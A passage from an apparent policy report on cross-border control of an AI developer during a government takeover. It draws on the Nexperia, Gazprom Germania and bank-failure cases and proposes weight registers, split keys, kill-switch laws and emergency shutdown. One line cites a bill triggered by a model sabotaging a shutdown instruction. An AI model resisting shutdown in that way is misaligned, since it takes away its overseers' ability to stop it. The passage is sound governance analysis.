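Orrick describes the first lawsuit under the law, which a Chinese engineering firm brought in 2024. A foreign customer had refused to pay the last $11.86 million for work on a ship because the United States had sanctioned the firm. A court in Nanjing was able to seize the ship because the vessel was in China, and it accepted the case even though the contract provided for arbitration. The customer obtained American permission to pay, and the parties settled within 39 days.

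In August 2026 the Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to two of Nexperia's Dutch companies, including their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that Chinese courts grant such orders routinely, and that this one concerned only businesses it had not controlled since October 2025. The freeze therefore had little effect on its daily operations, but it made the split harder to undo because the Dutch companies could no longer sell or transfer those stakes.

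Orrick thinks Wingtech is also using the suit to force Nexperia to negotiate. The court froze the assets before a trial had begun.

### The Dutch replies

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its temporary measures in place. It ordered the investigation because it found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care, and because it saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. The chamber deferred any finding of mismanagement until the investigators had reported.

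Wingtech won a smaller victory in September, when a court in Arnhem allowed it to have Nexperia's directors questioned under oath, though only about the repayment of a loan (Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren* (2026)).

On 2 November 2026, courts in the two countries issued conflicting orders. The Dongguan court barred the defendants from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or disposing of specified intellectual property. A judge in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trade mark rights. Nexperia's main Dutch company is the registered owner of the group's intellectual property worldwide (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

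Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese business in Amsterdam. It alleges that they built a separate supply chain that disrupted its operations and now competes with it. Wingtech rejects the allegations and the calculation of damages.

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber went further and, by Nexperia's account, found that Wingtech had abused the law and tried to weaken the officials the Chamber had appointed. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) sets out the terms of its order, mostly from Wingtech's filings. Wingtech had seven days to withdraw its demands in Dongguan for an end to the investigation and for the free transfer of shares. It may not use the Dongguan order of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling assets, or obstruct Nexperia's financing or partnerships. Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million each, or €5 million a day, up to €300 million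 in total.

Wingtech says the Dutch court's ruling amounts to an anti-suit injunction, an order against pursuing a case in another country's courts. It also says the ruling has no effect in China and lacks any factual basis. On 16 November it said it would appeal. It also warned that anyone who helped to breach the Dongguan court's orders could be liable under Chinese law, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

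A Chinese court is unlikely to collect the Dutch fines. But Wingtech still owns Nexperia's shares, which are in the Netherlands, and Dutch creditors can normally seize a debtor's property there. If Wingtech ignored the ruling, it might lose some of its shares in the company it is trying to recover.

### Who broke up the company

The court-appointed officials blame Wingtech and the local managers in China, who they say separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the group and put them under Wingtech's control. The officials deny wanting to divide Nexperia or expropriate its owner. In November 2026 they planned to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake, but said they had not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership.

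Wingtech blames the Dutch authorities for taking away its control of Nexperia and the Dutch managers for cutting off wafer supplies. It says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of everything else. The Chinese commerce ministry has called the court's ruling against Wingtech a key obstacle to a solution (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

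The two accounts of the wafers may describe the same payment dispute. Nexperia says the Chinese unit would not accept deliveries on commercial terms, while Wingtech says the Dutch side stopped supplying it. The Enterprise Chamber dates the split to the weeks after its measures of October 2025, which suggests that the intervention triggered it. But the intervention did not make a split inevitable, since the Malaysian and Philippine plants were under the same Dutch order and new managers and stayed with the group. The Chinese managers could break away because a government, a court and the ultimate owner supported them.

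The break has also hurt Wingtech. Digitimes reports that Wingtech's auditors could not get financial records from the Dutch side and declined to give an opinion on its 2025 accounts, which led to a delisting warning. In January 2026, Wingtech began international arbitration, seeking up to $8 billion in damages.

### Gazprom Germania

Germany had an easier time keeping Gazprom Germania together in 2022, but paid more for it. The company was the German subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, and owned gas traders, storage sites and pipeline interests. At the end of March, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom gave up the subsidiary in an opaque transfer, and the new owner ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the German economics ministry made the federal energy regulator its trustee, with the shareholders' voting rights and the power to replace managers.

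Germany took over the German company, and through it the subsidiaries in places such as London and Singapore, but left the parent in Russia alone. The subsidiaries' host states did not encourage local managers to break away, and the group had no essential factory in Russia for the Russian government to take back.

Gazprom Germania did depend on Russian gas. In May, Russia banned its companies from dealing with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries. The group lost about 10 million cubic metres of gas a day and had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices to fulfil its contracts. Germany lent the company around €10 billion in June, renamed it Securing Energy for Europe and took full ownership in November. The ban also hurt buyers elsewhere. The group's Singapore company stopped delivering gas to GAIL, an Indian state company, and in 2025 agreed to pay it $285 million.

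ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) mentions the German case as a precedent, along with Poland's takeover of gas companies linked to Gazprom. The Dutch had a harder problem because part of Nexperia's production line was in China, the country that objected. The Dutch and Chinese governments could each enforce their decisions at home, but each then found that the other controlled something Nexperia needed.

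### What carries over to an AI developer

Suppose the United States took over the example developer's parent and Britain objected. If the London directors refused instructions and a British court protected them, the parent's shares in the London subsidiary might give it as little control as the Dutch companies' shares in Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries gave them. Control would depend more on who held the bank accounts, administrator passwords and cloud contract, and the London directors might hold all of them.

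The developer's new managers would also be at personal risk. Wingtech sued three executives by name, and China had already kept two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. An American law could protect the managers from lawsuits in the United States, but not in London or Beijing. China's sanctions law would apply only if the takeover harmed Chinese citizens or organizations, for example by forcing out a Chinese shareholder or excluding Chinese researchers. It would also have less force against a developer with no property or staff in China.

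The US government would have to decide early what it could later offer as a concession. If it used an executive order alone, it could withdraw the order in return for a host state's help. But if a judge had also appointed an administrator, as the Enterprise Chamber did, the government could not promise to remove that person.

Other parts of the dispute depended on physical goods. China's export block worked because carmakers needed finished chips and had few other suppliers. Nexperia was still adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines more than a year after the block, whereas an AI service can move its users to data centers in another country within hours if spare chips are available there.

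Both halves of Nexperia also had a reason to bargain because each needed the other's products. The Chinese unit took about five months to start making chips without European wafers. But a London office with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power could run the model on the first day, and would need the parent only for later models.

Nexperia can also use its patents against rival chips imported into the EU, because customs officers can stop shipments. If the London office broke away with the weights, it could sell the model's answers over the internet, where customs officers couldn't stop them.

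## Why host states cooperate or keep what they hold

When Nexperia split, the Dutch and Chinese governments each used the part of the company they could reach. Regulators call it ring-fencing when a host authority keeps local assets for local purposes instead of releasing them to the group. A host state that shares the home state's aims may still do this if it believes releasing the assets would leave its own citizens worse off. *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2019) uses a mathematical model with two countries and two regulators to work out when a failing bank's assets would be ring-fenced.

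### A model of two regulators

The bank in the model has one subsidiary in each of two countries, say the United States and Britain. Both subsidiaries take deposits and other short-term loans, which lenders can withdraw if they get nervous. The bank also issues loss-absorbing capital, meaning shares and long-term debt whose holders bear losses before depositors do.

In a crisis both subsidiaries earn little, but one of them receives extra cash, Δ. Nobody knows beforehand which one. The American subsidiary receives it with probability θ₁ and the British one with probability θ₂, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

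The regulators can plan a joint resolution, in which the two countries share the loss-absorbing capital and the subsidiary with extra cash sends half of it to the other subsidiary. Or they can plan separate resolutions, in which each country relies on capital held locally and the bank breaks up.

The joint plan has two advantages. Each subsidiary can count on at least Δ/2 of extra cash, so it can safely take more deposits, and each additional dollar of safe deposits brings a benefit of γ. The bank also stays whole and keeps its shared computer systems and cash management. A break-up would reduce each subsidiary's expected future value from W to λW, where λ is at most 1, so each country would lose (1 − λ)W.

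A single regulator responsible for both countries would choose the joint plan, but in the model each regulator cares only about its own country. Bolton and Oehmke note that their results also hold if regulators give foreign interests less weight than domestic ones.

The joint plan can fail at the start because one regulator refuses to sign. Both will sign only if neither expects to pay more, on balance, than it gains:

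q × |θ₁ − θ₂| × Δ/2 ≤ γΔ/2 + S

Here q is the probability of a crisis, and S is the separation cost that the joint plan avoids. S is the smaller of the cost of building duplicate systems in advance and the expected loss from a break-up without them, (q + γ)(1 − λ)W. If both subsidiaries are equally likely to have the extra cash, the left side is zero and both regulators sign. If one country would nearly always be the payer, its regulator may prefer a separate plan. The other country could pay it to join, but Bolton and Oehmke assume such payments are politically impossible.

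The plan can also fail in the crisis itself, when everyone knows where the cash is. The regulator that has it will release half only if keeping it would cost at least as much:

Δ/2 ≤ (1 − λ)W

Suppose the extra cash is $20 billion, each subsidiary's future value is $40 billion, and a break-up would destroy a fifth of that value, so λ is 0.8. The probability of a crisis is 0.1, γ is 0.01, and the American subsidiary has a 0.8 chance of receiving the cash. The United States expects to pay 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $0.6 billion. It expects to gain $0.1 billion from extra deposits and $0.88 billion from avoiding separation, if duplicate systems would cost more than that. The expected gains exceed the expected payment, so the United States signs. Britain also signs.

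When the crisis comes, the cash is in the United States. Sending $10 billion to Britain would now save the United States only $8 billion, so it keeps the money. If a break-up destroyed 30 percent of the value instead of 20, the United States would lose $12 billion, so it would send the money.

A broken agreement leaves both countries worse prepared than if they had never signed, because they have not set aside enough capital for separate resolutions. They then face a disorderly collapse or a bailout. Bolton and Oehmke therefore recommend separate plans, or a mixture of separation and sharing, wherever the second condition fails. In the mixture, each country holds enough capital locally to reduce the transfer to an amount the other would release. In the example, the transfer falls to $8 billion, and each subsidiary must borrow $2 billion less short-term than under full sharing.

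Banks and regulators have made similar choices. HSBC, whose national businesses are fairly independent, preferred to have them resolved separately. JPMorgan Chase planned a joint resolution, but its 2017 plan assumed as a precaution that foreign regulators would limit transfers. The Federal Reserve proposed that large foreign banks hold loss-absorbing capital of up to 18 percent in their American business, compared with a worldwide requirement of 21 percent. Bolton and Oehmke thought this went well beyond what the incentives required and left little capital to share across borders.

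Cooperation becomes harder as more countries join. If five countries share the $20 billion equally, the country holding the money has to give away $16 billion, so it will cooperate only if leaving the group would cost it at least that much.

According to the model, dependence on shared systems encourages regulators to cooperate. It also makes a failure to cooperate more damaging, as it did for Lehman's subsidiaries. The model covers a single crisis, with no punishment for a regulator that keeps the cash and no later dealings between the two countries.

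### When supervisors sign agreements

Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner collected agreements among bank supervisors in 93 countries for *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2022). The working-paper version covers 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. By 2013, 522 pairs, about 12 percent, had some agreement. Most of these provided only for sharing information or regular meetings. Only 51 pairs had an agreement on crisis management and resolution, and another 28 had a common supervisor.

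Beck and colleagues then compared the pairs on two indexes. One measured how far a bank failure in one country would spill over into the other, based on factors such as cross-border bank assets and a shared currency. The other measured differences between the countries, including language, distance and how they voted in the United Nations General Assembly. An increase of one standard deviation in spillovers raised the probability of an agreement by 9 percentage points, while the same increase in differences lowered it by 6. Agreements were also less likely when one country's banks mattered much more to the other country than the reverse.

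These findings fit the first condition in Bolton and Oehmke's model, since countries sign when a failure would hurt both and the burdens are fairly even. They cannot test the second condition, because a signed agreement does not show what a supervisor will do in a crisis. The researchers also assumed that a pair had no agreement when they found no information about it, although the results held when they left such pairs out.

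Banks were more stable when supervisory agreements covered more of their foreign business, but the effect appeared mainly at the smaller cross-border banks, perhaps because the largest had more ways around the agreements. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, found that banking groups moved lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries the agreements didn't cover. An AI developer could do something similar by renting computing power in a country that had not signed such an agreement.

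In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit held 24 percent of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its business there was only 0.4 percent of its balance sheet (Beck 2025). Small host states in this position often respond by ring-fencing. Beck also reports that during the financial crisis supervisors tended to intervene later in banks with more foreign assets and deposits, where foreigners would bear more of the cost of delay.

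### Fortis and Dexia

Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch financial group, looked like a good candidate for a joint rescue because it was important to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had long cooperated in monetary affairs. In 2007 Fortis had overstretched itself by joining two other banks to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. In the last week of September 2008, large clients withdrew their deposits and other banks stopped lending to it.

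Herring recounts that the three governments agreed to inject €4.7 billion, €4.0 billion and €2.5 billion, but each put its money into the Fortis bank in its own country rather than into the group as a whole. The withdrawals continued. Within days the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses, including Fortis's share of ABN AMRO, for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over nearly all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75 percent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Dutch and Belgian supervisors had exchanged information for years but still disagreed about how serious and urgent the situation was.

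The second condition roughly predicts this. The Dutch businesses could operate under Dutch ownership, so the Netherlands probably lost little by separating them, while staying would have meant sharing the losses of a group led from Belgium. But the case fits the model only loosely, because the governments had no joint plan to abandon and the Dutch paid for what they took, whereas the model rules out payments between governments.

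In the same autumn Belgium, France and Luxembourg kept Dexia, another cross-border bank, together. They jointly guaranteed its borrowing, with Belgium covering 60.5 percent, France 36.5 percent and Luxembourg 3 percent. The split roughly matched how much of the bank each country's public bodies and institutional investors owned, so the governments had a ready formula for sharing the burden. The arrangement lasted three years, until Dexia needed a second rescue in October 2011 and Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank.

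### Britain's freeze of Landsbanki's assets

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, had attracted over £4 billion from British savers through internet accounts called Icesave. It ran the accounts through a branch, so Iceland was mainly responsible for supervising the branch and insuring the deposits. On 6 October 2008 Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law that created new banks for domestic deposits and loans. The foreign branches stayed with the failed banks. The Icelandic authorities took control of Landsbanki the next day.

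Britain responded on 8 October with the UK Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008), which took effect ten minutes after ministers made it at 10 a.m. Ministers used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which also allows a freeze when foreign governments or residents threaten the British economy. The order froze nearly $4 billion of Landsbanki's UK assets, according to JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008). It also applied to funds that the Icelandic government held in connection with the bank.

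By that morning Britain had little to lose from ring-fencing, because Iceland had already separated the domestic bank from the foreign branches and ended the benefit of keeping the group together. Any assets Britain released might have left the country while British savers' claims stayed with the failed bank. Iceland had a treaty duty to treat domestic and foreign depositors equally, and Herring thinks other hosts may conclude from its failure to do so that they should "ring-fence first and negotiate later".

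The freeze strained relations between Britain and Iceland, an effect that Bolton and Oehmke's model leaves out. Iceland's ambassador wrote to British members of parliament in 2009 that Icelanders felt a close ally had branded them terrorists (ICEIDA, *Iceland responds to UK Treasury Select Committee's report in a letter*, 2009). Britain lifted the freeze that June, and Landsbanki (2009) welcomed this as a step toward getting the best price for its assets.

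Britain had an easier legal task with Kaupthing, another of the three Icelandic banks, because Kaupthing's main British business was a London subsidiary. On the day of the Landsbanki freeze, the government used special powers to move the subsidiary's internet deposits to another bank, ING Direct. A court put the rest of the subsidiary into administration. These steps protected British savers but hurt a sister bank on the Isle of Man, because about half of its assets were a claim on the subsidiary.

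### Silicon Valley Bank's British company

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on Friday, 10 March 2023. Its British business had been a branch until August 2022, when it became a separate company with its own capital, board and license because it had grown too large for British regulators to accept as a branch.

The Bank of England first announced it intended to put the British company into an insolvency procedure. Over the weekend it looked for a buyer, and early on Monday it used its resolution powers to sell all the company's shares to HSBC's British bank for £1. Customers, who together had about £6.7 billion on deposit, could keep using their accounts.

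The sale depended on there being a separate local company. The Bank of England transferred shares in a British company under British law, so it did not need recognition from an American court or regulator. The company also had its own capital and did not need funds from its failed parent. If the business had still been a branch, its loans and deposits would have belonged to the American bank, and the Bank of England would have had to work through the American receiver or open separate proceedings over the local assets.

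The American authorities protected all of the bank's deposits in the United States but not those at its Cayman Islands branch, whose depositors became ordinary unsecured creditors.

A separate company would not have been enough to preserve the local business without a willing buyer and sound assets. HSBC paid the American owner £1 and later recorded a provisional gain of about $1.5 billion on the purchase, so Britain preserved the business partly at the expense of the rest of the American group.

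### Applying the model to an AI developer

What follows is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the United States takes over the example developer's parent and asks each host state to disable or hand over the copies of the model on its territory. A host supports the takeover if

A ≥ K − R

A is the value to the host of what the United States promises in return, such as continued access to the model and protection against its dangers. K is the value of keeping the local copies or computing power, and R is the expected harm from retaliation or from an accident with a model the host cannot manage safely. In Bolton and Oehmke's model, K corresponds to the cash that a bank regulator could keep, and A resembles the benefit of staying in the group, but R has no equivalent.

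Suppose Norway values continued access and American safety support at $3 billion (A). Keeping the copy near Narvik would be worth $4 billion (K), but Norway expects American retaliation and the risk of an accident to cost it $2 billion (R). K − R is $2 billion, which is less than A, so Norway cooperates.

The UAE has more chips in this example and wants to develop its own models, so it values keeping the copy and the computing power at $9 billion. Retaliation or an accident would cost it $4 billion. American access would be worth $4 billion if the promise held, but the UAE sees only an even chance of that, so A is $2 billion. K − R is $5 billion, which is more than A, so the UAE refuses. Even a completely credible promise would raise A only to $4 billion, so the United States would also have to offer another $1 billion in benefits or threaten another $1 billion in costs, perhaps by withholding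 future chips.

An early agreement might not last if these values change. Suppose Norway signs, and the developer then trains a much more capable model. Keeping a copy is now worth $8 billion and promised access $5 billion, while R is still $2 billion. K − R has risen to $6 billion, which is more than the promised access is worth, so Norway would do better to break the agreement. A bank regulator has the same problem when the extra cash appears in its own country.

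### How copying changes the bargain

A host that keeps a copy of the weights takes nothing from the American copy. If the United States only wants to keep the service running, it might therefore let the host keep a copy in return for help with staff, customers or data centers. Bank regulators have no similar concession to offer, because if a regulator keeps $10 billion of a bank's cash, the rest of the group has $10 billion less.

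An American government that wanted exclusive control could not make this offer because a single remaining copy would defeat its aim, as in the earlier five-state calculation.

Copying also allows a host to cheat. A regulator waiting for $10 billion can see whether the money has arrived, but nobody can fully verify a deletion. A host that really deletes its copy gets A. One that only pretends to do so gets A + K if nobody finds out and K − R if somebody does. If d is the probability of discovery, and all of R is retaliation that follows discovery, honest deletion pays only if

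d × (A + R) ≥ K

With Norway's original numbers, A + R is $5 billion and K is $4 billion, so d must be at least 0.8. Norway would cooperate if it had to choose openly, but it would do better to keep a secret copy if it thought the chance of discovery was below 0.8. The calculation leaves out honesty and domestic law, which might restrain a real government. It also treats the copy's value as fixed, although a copy becomes less useful as newer models appear and may be worth less if other states have one too.

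### Repeated dealings and alliances

Governments deal with one another for decades, so a host that breaks its word in one crisis may lose help in the next. In the example, the UAE gains $3 billion more by refusing than by cooperating. Suppose refusal would also end future cooperation worth $0.5 billion a year, a loss not included in R, and that the relationship would otherwise have a 0.9 chance of surviving each year. The expected loss is then 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or $4.5 billion, which is more than the $3 billion gain, so the UAE would cooperate. If that chance were only 0.5, the expected loss would be $0.5 billion and the UAE would still refuse.

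Alliances can also help because allies may trust an American promise more, which raises A, and may depend on American protection, which raises R. Countries with similar voting records at the United Nations sign more supervisory agreements, which suggests that political closeness makes cooperation easier to arrange.

The bank cases give less reason to expect cooperation once a crisis has begun. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, authorities ring-fenced assets even where they had a long history of close cooperation. An ally may also expect a milder punishment than a rival would, which lowers R.

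Repeated dealings probably offset a host state's temptation to keep local assets when a takeover is meant to preserve a service, because each side needs the other's help every month and would soon notice if it stopped. They are a weaker safeguard when the takeover is meant to secure exclusive control. A government that believes one model will give it a lasting military or economic advantage may value that model more than many years of goodwill, and it may hope to repair the relationship later. Britain froze Landsbanki's assets for eight months even though Britain and Iceland were both NATO members.

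## A crisis management group for an AI developer

A host state has more reason to help with a takeover if it knows the plan in advance and trusts what the home state offers in return. Bank authorities try to achieve both through crisis management groups. No AI developer is known to have such a group, and the published proposals for handling AI crises internationally call for much less.

### Published proposals

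Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggests that the FSB could extend its crisis coordination to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the United Nations office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Existing organizations can act once a crisis affects their mandate, without waiting for governments to agree on a new treaty. Chatham House favors drafting treaty text early and leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until states come to approve it. That would make drafting easier, but a takeover would raise all three questions immediately.

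In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled partly on the FSB. They were concerned with AI's effects on relations between states and did not suggest a separate group for each developer.

The FSB treats AI as a risk to finance. In April 2026 it was collecting information from members on Anthropic's Mythos model so that regulators elsewhere could judge the danger of autonomous cyberattacks, according to Claims Journal (2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged governments to support the safe release of models, and the FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate. It could help banks prepare for the loss of an AI supplier, but it has no authority over the supplier.

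*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has the most signatures. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The request concerns the speed of research rather than control of a company.

None of these proposals covers recognition of a takeover.

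### Four bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward four proposals that would let the federal government halt a dangerous model, but none had become law.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July, after a security incident at OpenAI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models. After certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability. The bill does not limit such orders to American servers, so the example developer would presumably have to stop its model in Norway too.

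American officials would then check that the developer had obeyed, if necessary by inspecting the site. But the bill allows investigations abroad only where they are "consistent with applicable law". It does not set out a procedure for getting a host state's permission or require anyone to inform or consult foreign authorities. The developer would have to notify its users where practicable, so a British ministry that used the model might learn of the order from that notice. The developer would also have to preserve the weights, which investigators would need. But a host state that had just heard the model was too dangerous to run might suspect that the United States wanted the weights for other purposes too.

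The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reaches further. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knew about the order and acted with them to break it. On its face, that includes a British cloud company that kept the model running in Norway. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations up to ten years in prison. But an American court could enforce these penalties only against people and property it could reach.

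Under the same section, Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, while foreign authorities would receive nothing. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which could last 45 days.

The July text might also have obstructed a takeover. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the text's emergency section. That section lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model, but not buy the company's shares or replace its directors. A president who took over a developer to prevent a catastrophe might therefore have broken the law.

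In November, Lori Trahan released a revised version that adds a category of risk from AI systems that improve themselves (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). A later article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), compares it with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

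The comparison does not mention foreign assets or foreign authorities, and neither does the SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), though the bills' full text may cover them. The sponsors were asking experts for comments in November, so they could still add a duty to consult host states.

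### What existing bodies could contribute

The international network of government AI institutes could provide technical judgment. Its ten founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, and they have tested models together. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As the name suggests, its work is technical and does not include running an emergency. Norway and the UAE were not founding members, and most of the institutes cannot give a company orders.

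American developers already work with several of the agencies that a group would need. They have had models tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and have signed the EU's code of practice (OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*). But CAISI has a weaker legal position than a bank authority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and Congress has not yet established it by statute (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Under the FSB's standard, a resolution authority should have the power to sign agreements with its foreign counterparts and a legal mandate that strongly encourages cooperation with them.

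The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal backing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, so one Commission decision could cover all 27 member states, including Ireland. However, the rules exclude AI used exclusively for national security, and taking a model off the market does not delete its weights or change who controls them.

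The G7 lets leaders of large democracies reach one another quickly. It also has a 24-hour network of police contacts that one country can use to ask another to preserve electronic evidence. A request might protect the contents of a server within hours, but it would not put new managers in charge of the developer. Britain is the only G7 member among the example developer's four host states, although the EU takes part in G7 meetings.

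### Who would join

This section applies the bank rules to the example developer. The resulting arrangement is inferred from those rules, and no government is known to have proposed it.

As with banks, membership would require a material local presence, but for an AI developer the test should be what the local operation could do after a takeover. A country would qualify if it had a usable copy of the weights, enough computing power to serve a substantial share of users, staff whom the developer could not quickly replace, or a subsidiary with important contracts. One usable copy should be enough, however small the local business, because it can defeat an attempt to stop the model. Japan would join because a cloud company keeps a backup there, even though the example developer has no office there.

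Each government should send to the group an agency that can evaluate a model and one that can give binding orders. These could be the same agency, but at present they rarely are.

| State | What makes its presence material | Possible members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Parent, weights, most computing and staff | Commerce Department, including CAISI; the authority that carries out the takeover |
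| Britain | 300 researchers and a local copy | AI Security Institute; the Cabinet Office unit that screens investments |
| Ireland | EU contracts and a local copy | Enterprise ministry; national cybersecurity center; EU AI Office |
| Norway | Rented computing and running copies | National Security Authority; digital ministry |
| UAE | Rented computing and running copies | Cybersecurity Council; the authority over the data center |
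| Japan | A cloud company's backup | AI Safety Institute; national cybersecurity office |

The United States would chair the group as the home state. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), could coordinate the American side. But the Commerce Department would be a better chair, because host states would find it harder to believe that a takeover was about safety if an intelligence chief had planned it.

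Small groups keep secrets better, so it may be wiser to remove a copy of the model from a country than to add that country's government to the group. At its yearly review, the group could consider whether the Japanese backup was worth having. If the developer moved it to a country that was already a member, Japan could leave the group. Countries that had no copy but depended heavily on the model could belong to an outer circle that received warnings and help with replacements.

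### What members would share

The group's main document would be a register of every copy of the weights. It would record where each copy was, who could decrypt it, who controlled the building and which employees had administrator access. The FSB expects a bank to keep a similar inventory of its information systems and to be able to produce the data essential for a resolution within, for example, 24 hours. An AI developer's register would need to update automatically, since engineers can create a copy in minutes. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could check the register.

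A complete register would also be very useful to a thief, so each host state should see the full entries for its own territory and only a summary for the others. The weights, decryption keys and details of unrepaired security flaws should stay out of the shared files. The bank groups' confidentiality rules would probably be enough for everything else.

Securities law could force an early disclosure. A developer listed on a stock exchange, as Anthropic has been since November 2026, may have to promptly tell investors about important events. The FSB asks countries to allow banks to delay such announcements if they could disrupt a resolution, and a takeover law for AI developers would need a similar exception.

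The group could also practise more realistically than bank authorities can. Authorities cannot test a bail-in on a healthy bank, but the example developer could move users to other servers one night, withdraw the keys from its Norwegian site and measure how long the last copy took to stop.

### The cooperation agreement

An AI developer's cooperation agreement should set out separate promises for different kinds of takeover. A host state might readily help stop a dangerous model or preserve a service, but refuse to help a foreign government use the model for its own purposes. Cautious host states would probably not sign an agreement that covered all these cases with a single promise.

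The agreement would also set how much warning the home state gives the hosts. The home state could consult them for days before a takeover meant to preserve a service, but might give them an hour before an emergency shutdown. In return, the hosts would promise not to seize local copies first.

Crisis management groups for banks have no arbiter, but an AI developer's group could at least get an outside opinion. Two institutes from different member states could test the model and tell the group within a day or two whether they had reproduced the danger. Their opinion would not be binding, but it would give governments another source of information. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, allied governments had only the competing accounts of the company and American officials.

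#### A counterpart to equal treatment of creditors

A host state that gives up control of a model needs protection comparable to what local creditors get under the bank rules, and three promises could provide most of it.

First, the home state would use the model only for the purposes it had declared, and never against a host state or its residents. Second, users in host states would get access on the same terms as similar users at home. If the United States restored the service to hospitals in Ohio, hospitals in Oslo would get it back on the same day. Third, the home state would compensate suppliers and customers in host states for losses that equal access did not prevent, such as computing time they had already paid for.

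The promise of equal access is fairly easy to check, because a hospital knows whether the model works. The limits on use are much harder to verify. A court can examine how a bank's administrator paid creditors, but Norway cannot see what an American agency does with its own copy of the model. Inspectors could read the developer's usage logs, but an agency with the weights could run the model on a separate computer that kept no logs.

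A divided key could make the promise of access more credible. Suppose each host state, including Japan, holds one of five parts of a key to a sealed copy, and any three parts open it. If the United States broke its promise, three hosts together could restore their own service. The risk of misuse would also be smaller than if each host had a usable copy. If each would misuse a copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The chance that at least three would want to is less than 0.01. However, allies might well act together, and anyone who opened the copy once could duplicate it. The method would suit a service that the hosts wanted to preserve, but if a model must never run again, the group should delete the copies.

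### Recognition laws and contracts

Each host state would need a law for recognizing a foreign takeover of an AI developer, much as bank statutes provide for recognizing a foreign resolution. The most useful provision would be a temporary hold of up to 72 hours, starting as soon as the home state gave notice. During the hold, nobody in the host state could run, copy, move or delete the model, except to preserve a service that the host authority had approved. The authority would have to decide whether to recognize the takeover before the hold expired.

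A host state could refuse recognition if the takeover threatened its own security, if local users did not receive equal access, or if the owners had no fair hearing. Recognition would confirm the new managers' authority over local offices and protect local staff who followed their instructions in good faith. A host state reluctant to recognize foreign orders could instead take a supportive measure under its own law and order the cloud company to seal the copy.

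Contracts could take effect while officials were still deciding. The FSB wants banks' important service contracts to survive a resolution and to be transferable to a new owner. The example developer could ask its data-center and cloud suppliers to agree in advance to:

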